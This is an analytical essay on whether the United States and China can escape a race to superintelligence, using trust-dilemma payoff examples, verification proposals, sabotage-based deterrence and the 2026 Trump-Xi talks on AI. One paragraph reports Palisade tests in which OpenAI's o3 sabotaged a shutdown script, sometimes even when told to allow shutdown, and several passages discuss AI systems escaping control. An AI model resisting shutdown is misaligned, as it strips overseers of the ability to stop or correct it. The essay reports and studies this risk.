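Whether two governments can escape a race depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it fully trusted its rival. In a trust dilemma, each side most wants both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

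An example with invented numbers shows how much trust is needed. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must exceed 2/3.

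Verification can lower this threshold by making misplaced trust less harmful, even if the rival is no more honest. Suppose inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the state that held back to restart its own. Being the only one to hold back is still bad, but its payoff rises from 0 to 1.5. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds *p* + 2 when *p* is above 1/3.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible value of *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Early warning for the state that held back does not change this.

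In general, a state can expect to gain by holding back only if *p*, the probability that its rival will also hold back, exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). Here *a* is what the state loses by holding back when its rival races, and *b* is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. If *b* is zero or negative, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice.

| Case | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Trust needed |
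|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 | 0 | More than 2/3 |
| With verification | 3 | 1.5 | More than 1/3 |
| A race that can be won | 5 | 0 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman use numbers far more favourable to restraint, valuing mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. Their table appears to contain an error, since it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. With those numbers a state should hold back whatever its rival does, which is not the dilemma they describe. If the two figures are swapped, the necessary trust is only 1/9. This fits their claim that even far from perfect verification could make an agreement possible, but the result depends on how much better they assume mutual restraint to be.

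The value of racing alone depends largely on the risk of losing control. Suppose that a superintelligence its makers control is worth 5 and one that escapes is worth 0. With a 40 per cent risk of escape, racing alone is worth 3, as in the basic example. At 20 per cent it is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint, and below that no level of trust will stop the race. Trust between leaders therefore matters only if they believe the danger is substantial.

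Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a government races even though it sees the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building a system to below 10 per cent.

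Russia's invasion of Ukraine affects only *p* in this calculation. Moscow broke written commitments to respect Ukraine's borders, so other governments have reason to trust a rival's promises less and choose a lower *p*. This is a good argument for stricter verification, but if trust falls far enough, both sides will race even though both would be better off if neither did. The war does not affect whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers, so it is no evidence that a country could win an AI race.

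### Accidents and hostile intentions

The debate about Russia after 2022 was mainly over whether it acted out of fear or ambition. For some of the dangers of advanced AI, it matters much less which of these motives a state has.

| Danger | Does the rival's intention matter? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A state loses control of its own system | No | Its own caution, which is harder to afford in a race |
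| A rival loses control of a system that then causes harm abroad | No, only its competence and care | Shared safety research and early warning |
| A rival uses AI to attack or dominate | Yes | Defence, deterrence and limits that can be verified |
| A frightened state attacks a rival's data centres | Yes, as the frightened state sees it | Reassurance and better information |

An AI system that escaped control would threaten the country that built it, even if that country's rival were peaceful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, similarly argues to American readers that global limits may serve the United States better than racing if racing might kill everyone, including all Americans. Even a leader who wants to redraw borders wants to be alive and in power afterwards, so he can have a selfish reason to avoid building something he cannot control.

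Accidents with advanced AI are a stronger case for common security than most of the disputes in Europe, because each country is exposed to its rival's mistakes as well as its own. It therefore gains if the rival's engineers are careful. But a government can accept this in principle and still believe that its own engineers will manage the risks.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker for hostile use, because they assume that states mainly want to be safe. Critics of common security deny that this is true of Putin's Russia. If Beijing wanted superintelligence to dominate other countries, reassurance from Washington would not remove the motive. China could have the same doubts about the United States. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese planners could reasonably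 conclude that the United States wanted more than safety.

Negotiators cannot easily address accidents without also addressing hostile use, because both can involve the same system. A model powerful enough to escape control would also be powerful enough to give its owner an advantage. A government that believes it can keep control will see a proposal to stop development as a request to give up that advantage.

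There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about nuclear weapons. A former US national security adviser writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that a nuclear device might be somewhat larger or faster than expected, but governments "basically knew" what they were dealing with. Some experts expect AI to spread gradually over decades, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. He adds that AI talks must involve a wider range of participants. The Palme Commission could propose parity because armies can count tanks and missiles. It is much harder to tell when two countries' AI programmes are equal, or to get their leaders to agree that neither can win.

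### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States. They expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. In their view, American companies would obey the limits because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in leading models and advanced chips. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record in nuclear arms control.

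Some opponents of negotiating with China over advanced AI think there is almost no chance that China would hold back, and that verification cannot make up for this. The same model can write a legal brief or plan a phishing attack, and an inspector would see the same chips and the same building in either case. These opponents want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing rather than negotiate.

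Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion has some basis, but the historical evidence is more mixed than they allow. The Soviet Union violated agreements, but it also destroyed a whole class of missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons while American inspectors watched. Dodge and Hochberg describe how smugglers and foreign cloud services have helped Chinese customers get around existing chip controls, and they treat this as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. But weak enforcement is just as much a problem for the export controls they prefer.

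Dodge and Hochberg's treatment of loss of control is the weakest part of their paper. They recount tests by the research group Palisade in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. They write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and call limits on AI's spread extremely important. Yet they recommend greater speed without explaining how developers would find time to solve this problem. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section that describes these tests.

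### Can anyone verify an agreement?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers published by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need so much access that they could learn a rival's military and industrial secrets.

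Katzke and Futerman draw a more hopeful conclusion from Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research. They agree that a treaty on all AI would fail, but think a superintelligence project would stand out. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not yet depend on it. Governments could reveal less by keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Because both sides have so much to gain, they might also accept losing some secrets.

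Verification depends on a superintelligence project continuing to look unusual. Companies also build very large data centres for commercial models, so no one could tell from size alone what a developer was trying to make. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. An agreement could track chips and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, but the cap would have to fall as training methods improved.

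Vaynman and Volpe would focus on making military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would accept common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would join because governments would pay for compliant products and shut others out of valuable markets. Like the confidence-building measures of the 1980s, this would help rivals see what the other side is doing. It would do little about an accident in a civilian laboratory, because the dangerous system might not be military.

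The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that AGI would allow a country to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a perfect defence against them. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If he is right, a country would lose less by holding back alone, and gain less by racing alone, than many people assume. Restraint would then require less trust, but countries would also have less reason to accept intrusive inspections.

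Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller argues that their beliefs matter more for stability than the real capabilities, because a government that wrongly expects to lose everything may attack. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks a faster, more open race could be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also requires openness, which a country trying to win has good reasons to avoid.

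### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative to a treaty comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a situation called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyber attacks and, if these fail, bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should expect its own bid for dominance to succeed.

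Like common security, this approach starts from mutual vulnerability, but it relies on threats and does not require the rivals to trust each other. In the example, sabotage could turn a race that can be won into a trust dilemma. Suppose racing alone would be worth 5, but a rival has an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the racer with 2. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. A state should hold back if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. That threshold would be lower if the state could also protect itself by threatening sabotage.

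Mueller identifies several weaknesses in the idea. The victim of a covert attack may not know whom to blame, while a small attack that is easy to hide may not do much damage. America's AI industry is large and spread across many private companies, so the government would struggle to leave it vulnerable even if it wanted to. A rival that is falling behind might also be willing to accept retaliation against its own weaker industry. Above all, an attack meant to deter a race could start a war between nuclear powers, the first danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

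Mueller would combine deterrence with reassurance. He sees a conflict between the two, because a state cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Palme's supporters disagreed over whether common security should complement nuclear deterrence or replace it. For AI, complementing deterrence seems more realistic, since neither government is likely to give up its means of defence before it knows whether an agreement works.

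### China's Global Security Initiative

China applies the words "common security" to AI more prominently than any other government. Xi Jinping announced the Global Security Initiative at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, on 21 April 2022. The Palme Center and its partners launched their report in Stockholm the same day, but nothing suggests a connection. Xi had already used the initiative's central phrase, "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", in 2014.

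The initiative supports the UN Charter, respect for sovereignty and the peaceful settlement of disputes. It opposes unilateral sanctions and confrontation between blocs, and endorses indivisible security, the principle Russia had cited against NATO. Like Palme, Xi asks states to take one another's security concerns seriously. But Palme also wanted the rivals to negotiate parity and cut their arsenals, whereas Xi's initiative sets no limits on Chinese weapons.

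China extended the initiative to AI in stages. Its foreign ministry's concept paper of February 2023 lists the security risks of AI among the subjects for cooperation. That October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase from 2014. In July 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes similar arguments, putting the United Nations at the centre and criticising export controls and rules made by "small cliques".

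This vocabulary could help in negotiations with Beijing, because Chinese officials can accept mutual limits without appearing to adopt a Western idea, and American negotiators can ask them to apply their own principle to China's programme. In Washington, however, the phrase is more likely to sound like an argument against alliances and chip controls. When Xi announced the initiative, the US State Department complained that Beijing was repeating the Kremlin's language about indivisible security. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral frameworks for AI an "attack vector", though they object to China's whole approach rather than to this phrase.

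The initiative probably makes "common security" a worse label for a proposal aimed at Western governments, especially since 2022, but it does not weaken the argument that both countries could lose a race. Greminger made that argument in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, without using the phrase "common security".

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI several times in 2026, but put little in writing.

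| Date | Step | Was it written down? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Talks on AI guardrails in Beijing | No, they signed nothing |
| September | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Yes, in separate American and Chinese statements |
| September | A communication channel for AI incidents | Yes, in the same statements |
| November | Agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety | Known from press reports |
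| November | AI should remain under human control | Only in China's account |
| November | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | No, the US treasury secretary described it on television |

The Trump-Xi talks on AI in May ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* (Stan, 2026). But the American text from the September summit in Washington, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and promises a channel for incidents.

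The two governments' texts match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it artificial intelligence throughout. The difference matters little in practice, but it shows that one side may announce an agreement that the other side's text leaves out.

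The incident channel is the clearest common-security measure of the year. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began to break into American networks, Beijing could warn Washington that it was an accident, not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Without clear reporting rules, a government might hide an embarrassing failure. The channel also does not limit what either country may build.

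The White House quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A bilateral agreement could still meet this condition, since the United States would not have to submit to an international body. The condition would be much harder to reconcile with the UN-centred system that China prefers.

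Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. They agreed to set minimum safety rules for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

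The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This would cover far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear decisions. But no written statement from the talks includes it, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

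Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. He said this had "nothing to do" with the agreement on human involvement.

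He has a point, because a country can try to stay ahead in AI generally without trying to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell which goal the chip controls serve, and American leaders have not made it easier. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Mueller had advised the leading country to avoid this kind of talk, because a rival that believes such claims has more reason to race, or to attack before it loses.

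Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use that meeting to put the agreement on military decisions in writing and to define what counts as an AI incident.
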